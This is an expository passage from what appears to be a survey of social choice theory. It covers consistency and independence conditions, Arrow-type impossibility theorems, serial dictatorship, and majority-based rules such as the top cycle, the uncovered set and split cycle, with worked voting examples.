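Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2018), in *Positively Responsive Collective Choice Rules and Majority Rule*, question contraction consistency. They argue that when society chooses several options, it selects the set as a unit. If society declares A, B and C tied in Condorcet's cycle and C then withdraws, the earlier tie is no reason to keep both A and B, since a majority prefers A to B.

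An alternative to contraction consistency is Nash independence, named after John Nash, who used a similar condition in his theory of bargaining. It requires society's choice to stay the same when options it did not choose are removed. Neither condition implies the other. Choosing all three options in Condorcet's cycle and the majority winner from each pair satisfies Nash independence but not contraction consistency. Choosing only x from three options but both members of every pair satisfies contraction consistency but not Nash independence. Brandt and Harrenstein show that Nash independence corresponds to choosing, from each available set, the unique subset that is best according to a single relation on sets of options.

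May's theorem for two options assumes anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Horan and colleagues extend positive responsiveness to more than two options. Under their condition, if society chooses x and one voter raises x past y, or into or out of a tie with y, then society still chooses x, does not choose y, and chooses nothing new.

Many rules, including every points system that gives strictly more points for a higher place, meet May's three conditions when there are more than two options. But these points systems violate Nash independence. Suppose three voters rank the options z, x, y, two rank them x, y, z, one ranks them x, z, y and one ranks them y, z, x. Options x and z have three first places each, and x has three second places to z's two, so x wins under every such system. If the losing option y is removed, z beats x by four votes to three.

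When individual rankings have no ties and some option beats every other by majority vote, only one rule meets all four conditions, and it chooses that option. This result naturally extends May's theorem. But on the full domain, no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three voters and three options.

The proof uses May's theorem, which implies that society must decide pairs by majority vote. Let voter 1 rank the options x, y, z and voter 2 rank them z, x, y. Voter 3 ranks y first and x and z tied below it, and any other voters are indifferent among all three. Then x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z.

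Society cannot choose just one option here. Each option loses to or ties with another, and with the third option removed, Nash independence would require society to choose the same option alone from the remaining pair, contrary to majority rule. Society cannot choose just x and y either, because with z removed it would still have to choose both, although x beats y. So society's choice must include z.

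Now let voter 3 raise z into a tie with y, above x. This improves z against both x and y, so by positive responsiveness society chooses only z. By Nash independence it must also choose only z from {y, z}. But voter 1 prefers y, voter 2 prefers z and everyone else is indifferent, so majority rule produces a tie.

The impossibility still holds when individual rankings have no ties, provided that there are at least three voters and three options, and at least four of one or the other. With exactly three of each, one rule satisfies the conditions. It chooses the option that beats both others if there is one, and otherwise chooses all three. Under this rule, any change that raises an option in a Condorcet cycle makes that option the sole winner.

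*Weak rationalizability and Arrovian impossibility theorems for responsive social choice* (Duggan 2019) describes the structure that remains when no single relation explains society's choices. Every contraction-consistent choice function can be built from a fixed collection of acyclic relations. We find the undominated options under each relation, take the options common to certain groups of these sets, and combine the results. The group of two that kept both members of every pair is a simple case because it combines the undominated options of two relations. Under expansion consistency, society chooses the undominated options of a relation that can change with the available set, but only in a restricted way.

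Duggan then strengthens expansion consistency to a condition he calls delta-star. Together with Pareto optimality, independence and positive responsiveness of the social preferences that choices reveal, delta-star gives some individual nearly dictatorial power. According to Horan and colleagues, Duggan also derives an impossibility in the same paper from expansion consistency and a weak form of Nash independence. This theorem requires less responsiveness than the 1976 theorem on contraction consistency. So giving up contraction consistency is not enough to avoid concentrated power.

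### Can choices be inconsistent in themselves?

All these theorems treat certain patterns of choice as faults. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose the medium slice from a large, a medium and a small one. If the large slice is removed, she will take the small one. This violates contraction consistency, but her rule explains it. The same choices would be puzzling in someone who only wanted as much cake as possible. Groups can follow such rules too. A mediator who always proposes the middle option as a compromise will choose a budget of three million when the options are one, two, three,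 four and five million, but four million when the two lowest are removed.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply that the theory can take account of norms. The norm first excludes some options, and the chooser then takes the best of the rest. The guest's choices then fit a simple preference for more cake. But Sen is still partly right, because someone has to specify the norm before testing the choices.

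Sen also extended Arrow's theorem to social choices with no internal consistency conditions. His version gives groups the power to keep an option from being chosen whenever a certain other option is available, whatever else is in the set. Kretz and Puppe object that this is far from Arrow's independence, and that the definition of power brings back the links between different sets that dropping consistency was meant to remove.

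The best reason to require consistency of society's choices is Plott's external one, that it protects against whoever controls the agenda. This reason applies to a legislature that eliminates proposals in stages. It is much weaker for an election where voters rank all the candidates on one ballot, because there is no sequence of choices to manipulate. A candidate's decision to stand can still change the result, but whether that is a fault depends on whether voters' opinions of that candidate are relevant evidence about the others.

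## How little consistency is enough under stronger independence

Pairwise independence restricts only choices from pairs. Arrow's own condition, independence of infeasible alternatives, requires that society's choice from any set depend only on how individuals rank the options in that set.

On its own, independence is easy to satisfy, as Kretz and Puppe stress. Applying the Borda count separately to each available set, as in the earlier seven-voter example, satisfies it. Society could instead compute Borda scores once, from the full list, and choose the available option with the highest score. Every choice then follows one fixed ranking, so choices from different sets are perfectly consistent, but independence fails. Suppose the last three of the same seven voters swap x and z.

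| | Two voters | Two voters | Three voters, before | Three voters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | z | y | y |
| Middle | y | x | z | x |
| Worst | z | y | x | z |

The swap raises x from 13 points to 16, while y stays at 15. The choice from {x, y} therefore changes from y to x, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

One version of the Borda count is independent and the other is consistent. Adding surprisingly little consistency to independence leaves only dictatorship.

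### One link between the full set and the others

Man and Takayama assume finitely many individuals and options, with at least three options, and a choice from every non-empty set of options at every profile. They impose three axioms.

- Strong unanimity: suppose everyone finds y at least as good as every other option in a set, and for each of those other options someone strictly prefers y. Then society chooses only y from the set.
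- Independence of infeasible alternatives, in the form just given.
- Independence of losing alternatives: if a smaller set contains some of the options that society chooses from the full set, society chooses exactly those from the smaller set.

Only serial dictatorships satisfy all three. The first person in a fixed order narrows the available set to their favourites, the second narrows those to their own favourites, and so on. If everyone is indifferent among the options that remain, a fixed ranking, which may contain ties, decides among them.

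No axiom is redundant. The separate Borda count violates only the third, the full-list Borda count violates only the second, and a rule that always chooses everything available violates only the first.

The third axiom, independence of losing alternatives, looks much weaker than the consistency in Arrow's theorem. Arrow's theorem assumes a complete and transitive social ranking, and the counterpart of that assumption for choices is Arrow's Choice Axiom, which requires the same agreement between any set and any of its subsets. Independence of losing alternatives compares smaller sets only with the full set, and it doesn't restrict the choice from a set that contains none of the full set's winners.

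Suppose society chooses w from {w, x, y, z}, x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y}. The last two choices violate Arrow's Choice Axiom but not independence of losing alternatives, because w is in neither set.

If w now moves to the bottom of everyone's ranking, society still chooses x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y}, by independence of infeasible alternatives. It can no longer choose w from the full set, because it would then have to choose w from {w, x}, where strong unanimity requires x alone. All its choices from the full set therefore lie in {x, y, z}, so they must match its choice from that set, which is x. But if society chooses x from the full set, it must also choose x from {x, y}, which contradicts its choice of y.

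The same argument works for any set and subset, because we can treat a set as the full set once we move it to the top of everyone's ranking. The three axioms therefore imply Arrow's Choice Axiom. Most of the consistency here comes from independence, which extends a requirement on the full set at one profile to smaller sets at another.

Arrow's theorem could finish the proof from this point. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) prove the choice version of the theorem this way in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*. Choices from pairs define a complete and transitive social relation that satisfies pairwise independence and the Pareto principle, so there is a dictator over pairs. The dictator's power extends to larger sets because, if society chose y from a set containing an option x that the dictator prefers, it would also have to choose y from {x, y}, which contradicts the dictator's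 power over pairs.

### Finding the dictators directly

Man and Takayama's proof does not rely on Arrow's theorem or on the assumption, used in many proofs, that extra support helps an option. In an example with only two admissible profiles, all three axioms hold even though society's choice changes from x to y when one voter moves x above y.

The proof begins with a lemma. If everyone's favourite is either x or y, society chooses nothing else from the full set. Suppose it chose some other option z. Raise x to second place for everyone who ranks y first. Everyone now prefers x to all options other than y, so society can choose only x or y from the full set. It still chooses z from {y, z}, because no comparison of those two has changed. If it chose y from the full set, it would have to choose only y from {y, z}, so it must choose x alone. Raising y to second place instead, for everyone who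 ranks x first, shows in the same way that society would choose y alone. Society therefore chooses x from {x, y} at one profile and y at the other. This contradicts independence, because everyone ranks x and y the same way in both.

The next step uses Condorcet's cycle, with every other option at the bottom.

| | Group S | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet profile | x, y, z | y, z, x | z, x, y |
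| Modified profile | x, y, z | z first, the rest in any order | z first, the rest in any order |

Society must choose at least one of the three options at the Condorcet profile. Let x be an option it chooses, and let S be the group that ranks x first. Everyone compares x and z the same way in the Condorcet and modified profiles, so society chooses x from {x, z} in both, perhaps along with z. At the modified profile, the lemma implies that society can choose only x or z, or both, from the full set. It must choose x there, because otherwise it would choose z alone from {x, z}. Since society chooses x but not y from the full set, it chooses only x from {x, y}. People outside S may rank x and y in any way, so S is decisive for x over y. Similar profiles show that S is decisive for every pair.

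If S has more than one member, we can divide it into two parts, give each part a different Condorcet ranking, and give everyone else the third. S can exclude the outsiders' favourite, so society chooses the favourite of one part of S, and by the previous argument that part is decisive. Repeating the split leads to one person, the first dictator, as in the standard proof of Arrow's theorem. Man and Takayama find the second dictator by making the first indifferent among all options and applying the argument to everyone else.

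The order of dictators is fixed because strong unanimity still applies when the first dictator is indifferent. Strong unanimity also rules out the company in the earlier example, which could follow an imposed order when the chief executive is indifferent, even if everyone else objects. Man and Takayama later extended the theorem to some infinite sets of options.

### Choices only from large sets

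These arguments rely heavily on choices from pairs, which a society may never face. Grether and Plott (1982) showed in *Nonbinary Social Choice* that the impossibility holds without them. Suppose there are finitely many options, at least three, and society chooses from every set of at least k options but from no smaller set, where k is less than the total number of options. Then no rule satisfies all of universal domain, Arrow's Choice Axiom, independence of infeasible alternatives, the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship. The Pareto principle here means that society never chooses an option if everyone strictly prefers another available one.

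With ten options, k can be nine. Society then chooses only from the full set and the ten sets with one option missing, which are 11 of the 1,023 non-empty sets. If k were ten, only the full set would remain, so Arrow's Choice Axiom would require nothing and the Borda count would meet every condition.

Le Breton and Weymark explain why the usual proof fails. Suppose society chooses w and x from {w, x, y, z} and never faces a set of fewer than three options. We then can't tell from its choices how it ranks y against z, so there is no unique social ranking to which Arrow's theorem could apply.

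Grether and Plott therefore extend the rule to smaller sets one size at a time. To define the choice from a set one option smaller than those the rule already covers, they add an outside option, which everyone ranks just below the set's own options and above all the others. The Pareto principle ensures that society does not choose the added option. They combine the choices obtained with each possible added option and prove that the extended rule satisfies all the axioms. Repeating this step extends the rule to every set, so Arrow's theorem applies. Denicolò's *Some further results on nonbinary social choice* (1987) extends this approach and includes a version of Gibbard's oligarchy theorem that does not require choices from pairs.

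The theorem applies naturally to elections, because candidates can withdraw. Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, use it to give a short proof of a result by Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton. Suppose at least three candidates, none of them voters, may stand for one office, and voters' rankings have no ties. Suppose also that the winner depends only on how voters rank the candidates standing, that a candidate whom every voter ranks first among them wins, and that no loser can change the result by withdrawing when all the others stand. Then there is one voter whose favourite among the candidates standing always wins when at most one candidate is missing.

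So under any non-dictatorial procedure of this kind, the winner sometimes changes when a losing candidate withdraws. That possibility alone is a poor reason to prefer one voting method to another, though methods may differ in how often it happens.

The theorem depends on which options can be unavailable. Allan Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and John Weymark proved in 1987 that Arrow's conditions are compatible, even with the strong Pareto principle, if one particular option is in every available set. In a committee, that option might be the status quo.

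| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | s | A |
| Third | s | C | B |
| Worst | C | A | s |

Each option gets one point for every voter who prefers it to s and loses one for every voter who prefers s. B scores 3, A scores 1, s scores 0 and C scores −1. Society chooses the available option with the highest score, so if B is unavailable it chooses A. Ties go to the option with fewer opponents, and a serial dictatorship settles any that remain. The choices are consistent even though majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also satisfy independence, but only because s is always available, so its place in people's rankings is always relevant.

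### Choices from one fixed set

If society only chooses from the full set, there are no choices from different sets to compare. A condition Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 has much the same effect. If society chooses x but not y at one profile, it must not choose y at any other profile where each voter ranks x and y as they did at the first. The Borda count violates this in the seven-voter example, where society first chooses y but not x, and then chooses x.

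In *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and consistency of choice*, Denicolò (2000) shows that, for rules that choose only Pareto-optimal options, Hansson's condition holds exactly when Arrow's independence condition and Arrow's choice axiom both hold.

Arrow's Choice Axiom and independence together imply Hansson's condition. If society chooses x but not y from the full set, the choice axiom requires it to choose only x from {x, y}. By independence, it also chooses only x from {x, y} at any other profile with the same comparisons of x and y, so the choice axiom rules out choosing y from the full set there too. Conversely, we can define choices from a smaller set by moving that set to the top of everyone's ranking and seeing what society chooses from the full set. Hansson's condition ensures that these choices satisfy both of Arrow's conditions. Together with Pareto optimality, Hansson's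 condition therefore implies dictatorship, as the title of Denicolò's *Independent social choice correspondences are dictatorial* (1985) states.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also concerns a fixed set. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule has a dictator if it always chooses a single option, at least three options each win at some profile, and nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The Borda count fails the last condition. Suppose one of the last three voters ranks the options y, z, x and the other two rank them y, x, z. Then x and y tie at 15 points, and x wins if alphabetical order breaks ties. If one of those two voters reports y, z, x instead, x falls to 14 and that voter's favourite, y, wins.

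When rankings have no ties, Man and Takayama derive the theorem from their own result. Protection against misreporting implies that a winner keeps winning as long as nobody lowers it relative to another option. Since every option can win, strong unanimity follows. They then define choices from smaller sets by moving each set to the top of every ranking, as before. Rearranging options below the winner cannot change the result, so independence of infeasible alternatives holds. If the original winner belongs to the smaller set, moving that set to the top does not lower it relative to any option, so it still wins, which gives independence of losing alternatives.

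The derivation fails when individuals can be indifferent. Suppose society starts with person 1's favourites. Person 2 narrows them down if z is among them, and person 3 does otherwise. Alphabetical order breaks any remaining ties. Nobody can gain by misreporting, but the rule violates strong unanimity. If person 1 is indifferent among x, y and z, person 2 ranks y and z equally and above x, and person 3 ranks them z, y, x, society chooses y, although strong unanimity requires z. Person 1 is still a dictator, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds, but it no longer follows from Man and Takayama's theorem.

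Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2025) cover this case in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root of Arrow's and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems*. Their condition compares two situations, each consisting of a profile and an available set, with x and y available in both. If society chooses x in the first and y but not x in the second, then someone must strictly prefer x to some option in the first situation but find that option at least as good as x in the second. A technical clause also allows the change if someone who was indifferent between x and y in the first situation has altered their ranking.

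The seven-voter example violates this condition too. Society abandons y for x, although no option has risen relative to y in anyone's ranking.

Barberà and colleagues prove that the condition implies dictatorship if there are at least three options, the full set is among the available sets, every option in an available set is chosen from that set at some profile, and society chooses a single option whenever no individual ranking has ties. For rules that choose one option from a fixed set, the condition holds exactly when nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. For social orderings, Arrow's pairwise independence and Pareto principle imply the condition. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore both follow, with or without individual indifference.

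This condition, however, tells us less than Man and Takayama's axioms about how little consistency is enough, because it already contains all of Arrow's consistency. If only the available set changes and the profile stays the same, nobody's ranking has changed, so society cannot abandon x for y. When society can face every set, its choices must therefore come from a complete and transitive relation. The condition's independence requirement is comparatively mild, since the option that overtakes x may be unavailable in both situations.

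### Independence for each option separately

Kretz and Puppe's conditions for combining individuals' choice functions strengthen independence further, because whether society chooses x from a set depends only on who would choose x from that set. Under path independence, these conditions lead to the oligarchies described earlier. The result depends on which consistency conditions individuals and society must both meet.

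| Consistency required | What society can choose |
|---|---|
| Contraction and expansion consistency | Exactly what one fixed person would choose |
| Expansion consistency alone, with at least four options | The same, except that it may add options when choosing from the full set |
| Path independence | Everything that at least one member of an oligarchy would choose |

Most of the impossibility comes from expansion consistency. If society would choose x from {x, y} but not from {x, y, z}, this condition means it cannot choose x from {x, z}, so it must choose z. With four or more options, chains of such implications connect all decisions about sets smaller than the full one, so a person with power over one of these decisions has power over all of them. Adding an option to those chosen from the full set has no further consequences, because no larger set contains the full set. Society could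 therefore follow person 1 on every smaller set and choose from the full set everything that anyone would choose.

A milder condition lets society's choice from a set depend only on what each individual would choose from that set. Approval voting, which chooses the options that the most people would choose, satisfies this condition but violates contraction consistency. If three people rank the options xyz, yxz and zyx, from best to worst, and each would choose only their favourite available option, all three options tie. When z is unavailable, y beats x by two to one.

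The effect of independence is clearest when social preference is quasi-transitive. Gibbard's theorem allows oligarchies in this case, such as Sen's Pareto extension rule, but Kretz and Puppe's independence allows only dictatorship. If one person ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, Sen's rule keeps all three. If the second person's ranking becomes c, a, b, both people prefer a to b, so the rule eliminates b. Neither person would have chosen b from the three in either case, so Kretz and Puppe's independence requires society to treat b the same way in both, and Sen's rule violates it.

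Kretz and Puppe conclude that this casts doubt on whether Gibbard's oligarchies are examples of independent aggregation. That seems too severe, because the second person has moved b from second place to last, below an available option, and Arrow's independence has always allowed society to take account of that. The remaining step from oligarchy to dictatorship comes from ignoring this information, without requiring society to be more consistent.

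## Where acceptable rules appear: expansion consistency

In 1976, Suzumura and his co-authors proved that contraction consistency and positive responsiveness, together with Arrow's other conditions, give someone a veto when there are at least four voters. In another paper that year, Suzumura asked how much weaker the consistency requirement must be before an acceptable rule appears, and found that the boundary lies between two axioms that look almost the same.

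### From impossibility to possibility

An alternative x beats y if society chooses only x from {x, y}. Both axioms limit how much society's choices from larger sets can differ from its choices from pairs.

- Exclusion: if x beats y, society never chooses y from a set that contains x.
- Inclusion: if x beats y, society never chooses y from a set that contains x unless it also chooses x.

Contraction consistency implies exclusion, because a society that chooses y from the larger set must also choose it from {x, y}. Exclusion is slightly weaker. Suppose society chooses both options from every pair, only x from {x, y, z} and only y from {w, x, y, z}. No option beats another, so exclusion holds, but contraction consistency fails because it would require society to choose y from {x, y, z}.

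Exclusion is still strong enough for the 1976 impossibility theorem. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, exclusion would rule out all three options in {x, y, z}, but society must choose at least one. The base relation therefore has no strict cycle of three options, which is the only consistency the theorem's proof needs.

The impossibility disappears if the axiom stops excluding beaten options and instead requires society to choose any option that beats a chosen one. In the same cycle, choosing x requires choosing z, which beats x, and choosing z requires choosing y, which beats z. Society can satisfy the axiom by choosing all three.

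Georges Bordes had studied a rule that works this way in general, now usually called the top cycle. Society chooses x from a set S if, for every other option y in S, a chain of majority wins or ties within S leads from x to y. For pairs, this is majority voting. The other conditions in Suzumura's theorem concern only pairs, so the top cycle satisfies them, and with three or more voters it has no vetoer. It also satisfies inclusion, because if x beats y and society chooses y from S, a chain leads from x through y to every other option.

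The top cycle thus avoids vetoes while satisfying pairwise independence and positive responsiveness. But the theorem requires responsiveness only on pairs, and the top cycle violates the stronger version that Horan and colleagues apply to larger sets.

### Unanimous preferences in larger sets

The Pareto principle in this theorem also applies only to pairs. The following profile shows why this matters. It is the same profile in which, as shown earlier, turning majority cycles into ties led to universal indifference.

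| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | d | c |
| Second | b | a | d |
| Third | c | b | a |
| Worst | d | c | b |

Everyone prefers a to b. By two votes to one, b beats c, c beats d, d beats a, a beats c, and d beats b. The cycle from a to b to c to d and back to a gives every option a chain of wins to every other. The top cycle therefore contains all four options, including b, even though everyone prefers a to b.

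Society would choose only a from {a, b}, so the rule satisfies the Pareto principle on pairs. But it violates the version for all sets, which requires that society never choose an option if everyone prefers another available one. Under exclusion, the pairwise version implies the version for all sets, because if everyone prefers x to y, society chooses only x from {x, y} and therefore can't choose y from any larger set that contains x.

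Suppose society decides pairs by majority vote, satisfies inclusion, and chooses a from the full set in this profile. It must then also choose d, which beats a, then c, which beats d, and then b, which beats c. Starting from any other option also leads to all four, and choosing all four violates the Pareto principle. So no rule that decides pairs by majority vote can satisfy both inclusion and the Pareto principle on every set.

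The uncovered set violates inclusion instead. It consists of the options that no other available option covers. As defined earlier, x covers y if x beats y and every option that beats x also beats y. In this profile, a covers b because a beats b and the only option that beats a, d, also beats b. No other option is covered, so society chooses a, c and d.

The uncovered set satisfies the Pareto principle on every set. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who finds z at least as good as x strictly prefers z to y. So x beats y, and any option that beats x also beats y. But society now violates inclusion by choosing c and rejecting b, even though b beats c.

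The uncovered set and the top cycle both satisfy expansion consistency. Expansion consistency neither implies inclusion nor follows from it. If society chooses both options from every pair but only x from {x, y, z}, inclusion holds because no option beats another. Expansion consistency fails because society chooses y from {x, y} and {y, z} but not from their union.

### Individual rights and unanimous preferences

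Suzumura also warned that inclusion does not remove the "liberal paradox", which Amartya Sen published in 1970. The paradox concerns rules that give each of at least two people the right to decide between at least one pair of options. Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
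| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each person has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. In these two pairs, "nobody" therefore beats "Prude", and "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both people prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto principle on every set rules out "Lewd" when all three options are available. By inclusion, society cannot choose "nobody" without also choosing "Lewd", so it cannot choose "nobody" either. It then cannot choose "Prude", because "nobody" beats it, so no option remains.

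The general conflict between universal domain, inclusion, the Pareto principle on every set and such rights follows from a 1972 paper by Raveendra Batra and Prasanta Pattanaik. The conflict does not depend on pairwise independence, so weakening that condition would not remove it.

Expansion consistency alone does not produce this contradiction. Each option loses one of its two pairwise comparisons, so expansion consistency never requires society to choose it from the full set. Society could choose only "nobody". Lewd could object that he has a right to read the book rather than have nobody read it. If such rights also apply when other options are available, they exclude "nobody" and "Prude", unanimity excludes "Lewd", and the contradiction returns without any consistency condition.

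### Preferences that depend on the available set

Contraction and expansion consistency together imply that one complete, acyclic relation explains all of society's choices. Expansion consistency alone allows the relation to vary with the available set, within limits. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) calls choices "locally rationalizable" if each available set S has its own relation that meets three conditions.

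- The relation is complete and acyclic.
- Society chooses the options in S to which it prefers no other option in S.
- If society prefers x to y in S, it also prefers x to y in every smaller set that contains both.

Removing options therefore never cancels a strict preference, but adding options can turn it into a tie. Without the last condition, any choice function would qualify, because society could prefer every option it chooses to every option it rejects.

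Christopher Tyson proved in 2008 that choices are locally rationalizable exactly when they satisfy expansion consistency, and Duggan proved it again in 2019. To see why local rationalizability implies expansion consistency, suppose society chooses x from both S and T but not from their union. Society must then prefer some y in the union to x. This y belongs to S or T, say S. The preference also holds in S, so society could not have chosen x from S.

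For the converse, we say that society prefers x to y in S if it never chooses y from any subset of S that contains x. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because society would then be unable to choose anything from the set of options in the cycle. They also hold in subsets of S, which offer fewer opportunities to choose y.

Now suppose society prefers nothing in S to y. Then for every other option x in S, society chooses y from some part of S that contains both x and y. The union of these parts is S, so expansion consistency requires society to choose y from S. Conversely, if society chooses an option from S, then by the definition it prefers nothing in S to that option. The new relations therefore reproduce all of society's choices.

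A rule that violates expansion consistency can be repaired by adding options to its choices, and Brandt and Dong show that there is a unique smallest way to do this. Suppose, for example, that no voter's ranking has ties and society chooses every voter's favourite. The smallest repair is to choose every option that voters do not unanimously rank below some other option. Society already chooses such an option from every pair containing it, because at least one voter prefers it to the other option, so expansion consistency requires society to choose it from larger sets too.

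### Breaking majority cycles locally

The top cycle, the uncovered set and a newer rule called split cycle all decide pairs by majority vote. In larger sets, they differ in which majority wins they disregard to avoid cycles. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit developed split cycle, which also takes into account the margin of each win, meaning the number of voters who prefer the winner of the pair minus the number who prefer the loser.

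| Rule | When society prefers x to y in S | Properties of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | No chain of majority wins or ties in S leads from y to x | Transitive |
| Uncovered set | x beats y, and so does every option in S that beats x | Strict preference is transitive |
| Split cycle | x beats y by more than the smallest margin in each chain of wins in S from y to x | Acyclic |

Removing other options can only make these conditions easier to satisfy. All three rules are therefore locally rationalizable, and so expansion consistent.

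In the three-voter profile, split cycle agrees with the uncovered set. Alternative a beats b by a margin of three. The only chain of majority wins from b back to a goes through c and d, with a margin of one at each step, so society still prefers a to b. Every other majority win has a margin of one and belongs to a cycle in which no win has a smaller margin. Split cycle disregards these wins and chooses a, c and d.

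With seven voters, the same options can beat each other by different margins.

| | Two voters | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | d | b |
| Second | c | a | c |
| Third | d | b | d |
| Worst | b | c | a |

Now a beats b, a beats c and d beats b by four votes to three, while b beats c, c beats d and d beats a by five to two. The top cycle and the uncovered set depend only on which option wins each pair, so they choose the same options as before. Split cycle ignores the three narrow wins, so it chooses only b, the one option that the uncovered set rejects.

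Choosing b can be defended because it loses only by single votes, whereas every other option loses to something by three. The objection is that a does at least as well as b against every other option. Which rule seems better here depends on whether narrow and large victories should count equally, which expansion consistency does not settle.

The profile also shows that split cycle's strict preferences need not be transitive. Society prefers b to c and c to d, but not b to d, because a majority prefers d to b. If c withdraws, d beats both remaining options and becomes the sole winner, so a losing option can change the result. Expansion consistency allows this because d loses to c, so the condition does not require d to win when c is available.

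Transitive strict preferences do give some protection against withdrawals. Brandt and Dong restate Tyson's result that such preferences are possible exactly when a rule satisfies expansion consistency and removing only rejected options never creates new winners. For fully transitive preferences, the exact condition is one that Bordes introduced. If society chooses at least one member of S from a larger set T, it must also choose from T everything it would choose from S. Among rules that satisfy Bordes's condition and make the same choices from pairs, the top cycle chooses the fewest options, so its lack of selectivity results from the condition itself.

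### Choosing a set as a unit

Brandt and Harrenstein relax Arrow's rationality requirement in another way. They keep only Nash independence, under which removing rejected options never changes the choice. They call choices that satisfy this condition "set-rationalizable" because a single relation on sets of options can explain them. Path independence is equivalent to Nash independence combined with contraction consistency.

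Points systems violate the condition, as shown earlier, but the top cycle satisfies it. Every option in the top cycle beats every option outside it, so a chain between two members never needs to pass through a rejected option. Removing rejected options therefore leaves the top cycle unchanged.

The uncovered set, however, can change when an unchosen alternative is removed. Suppose w beats x, y and z, v beats w and z, x beats v and z, y beats v and x, and z beats y. Only z is covered, by w, so society chooses v, w, x and y. With z present, y does not cover x, because z beats y but loses to x. Without z, only w beats y, and w also beats x, so y covers x and society no longer chooses x.

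Bhaskar Dutta's minimal covering set solves this problem. It is the smallest set in which no member covers another and any outside option would be covered if added. In the example, it consists of v, w and y, with or without z. Brandt and Harrenstein show that it is set-rationalizable and that, if it selects the same set from S and T, it also selects that set from their union.

Set-rationalizability and expansion consistency are independent. The uncovered set satisfies only expansion consistency. When rankings have no ties, the rule that chooses every option some voter ranks first satisfies only set-rationalizability. For example, if one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, this rule violates expansion consistency because it chooses b from {a, b} and {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}.

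### The conflict with single winners

The uncovered set and split cycle can still leave several winners. Anonymity and neutrality make ties unavoidable in symmetric cases such as Condorcet's cycle. In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) show that expansion consistency produces further ties that symmetry does not explain.

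Binary expansion consistency is a weak form of expansion consistency. It requires that if a candidate wins an election, and would be the sole winner in a two-candidate race against a newcomer, that candidate must still win when the newcomer joins the election. This prevents one kind of spoiler. In the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, polling suggests that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush without Ralph Nader on the ballot. Plurality voting violates the axiom because adding Nader could make Gore lose, even though Gore would also have beaten Nader in a two-candidate race.

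Consider four candidates with these margins.

| Winner of the pair | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| d | b | 12 |
| d | c | 10 |
| b | c | 8 |
| a | b | 6 |
| c | a | 4 |
| a | d | 2 |

A theorem of Bernard Debord guarantees that any such set of even margins comes from some profile. Among a, b and c, split cycle discards c's narrow win over a and elects a. When d joins, a still wins because it beats d. Among a, c and d, split cycle discards a's win over d and elects d. When b joins, d still wins because it beats b. So a and d both win in the full field, although no two margins are equal.

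A method called ranked pairs avoids this tie. It accepts majority wins from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It elects only a from the full field, but it elects d from a, c and d. So d loses the election when b joins the race, even though d beats b by 12 votes.

Holliday and colleagues prove that with four candidates, no anonymous and neutral method both satisfies binary expansion consistency and elects a single winner whenever all the margins are non-zero and different. With only three candidates, split cycle and ranked pairs do both. The researchers used a computer solver to prove the theorem for methods that depend only on margins, and then extended it to all methods.

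Another theorem allows more than one winner. It requires only that a method elect a single winner from any two candidates who are not tied by majority vote, and that adding a candidate who loses to a current winner never increase the number of winners. These requirements are compatible with anonymity, neutrality and binary expansion consistency for up to five candidates, but not for six.

Giving up neutrality makes single winners possible. Suppose the constitution lists the candidates in a fixed order and elects the first one who does not lose to anyone lower on the list. This method satisfies expansion consistency and always elects one person, but the order of the list can decide the election. In both the three-voter and seven-voter profiles, c wins if the list is alphabetical and a wins if it is reversed.

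The theorem for four candidates matters in practice because large electorates rarely produce two equal margins. If society adds an anonymous and neutral tie-breaking method that leaves a single winner in these elections, the combined method must violate binary expansion consistency and allow spoilers. Drawing lots avoids this but leaves part of the decision to chance, which is a serious drawback, though a smaller one than giving some voter a permanent veto.

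### Independence when preferences depend on context

For each available set, the top cycle, the uncovered set and split cycle use only individuals' rankings of the options in that set. They therefore satisfy Arrow's independence of infeasible alternatives as well as pairwise independence. (They do not satisfy Kretz and Puppe's stricter independence, under which expansion consistency leads to near-dictatorship.)

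If we fix one large set and treat society's preferences within it as a social relation, however, that relation can violate pairwise independence. In the seven-voter profile, a beats b by four votes to three, but split cycle does not rank a above b. If every voter moved c and d to the bottom without changing how they rank a against b, split cycle would rank a above b.

Some violation of this kind is unavoidable. When there are at least four options and more options than voters, Blair and Pollak's theorem implies that any acyclic rule satisfying the Pareto principle and pairwise independence gives someone a veto over some pairs. On a fixed set, the relations for the uncovered set and split cycle are acyclic, satisfy the Pareto principle and give no one a veto, so they must violate pairwise independence in such cases.

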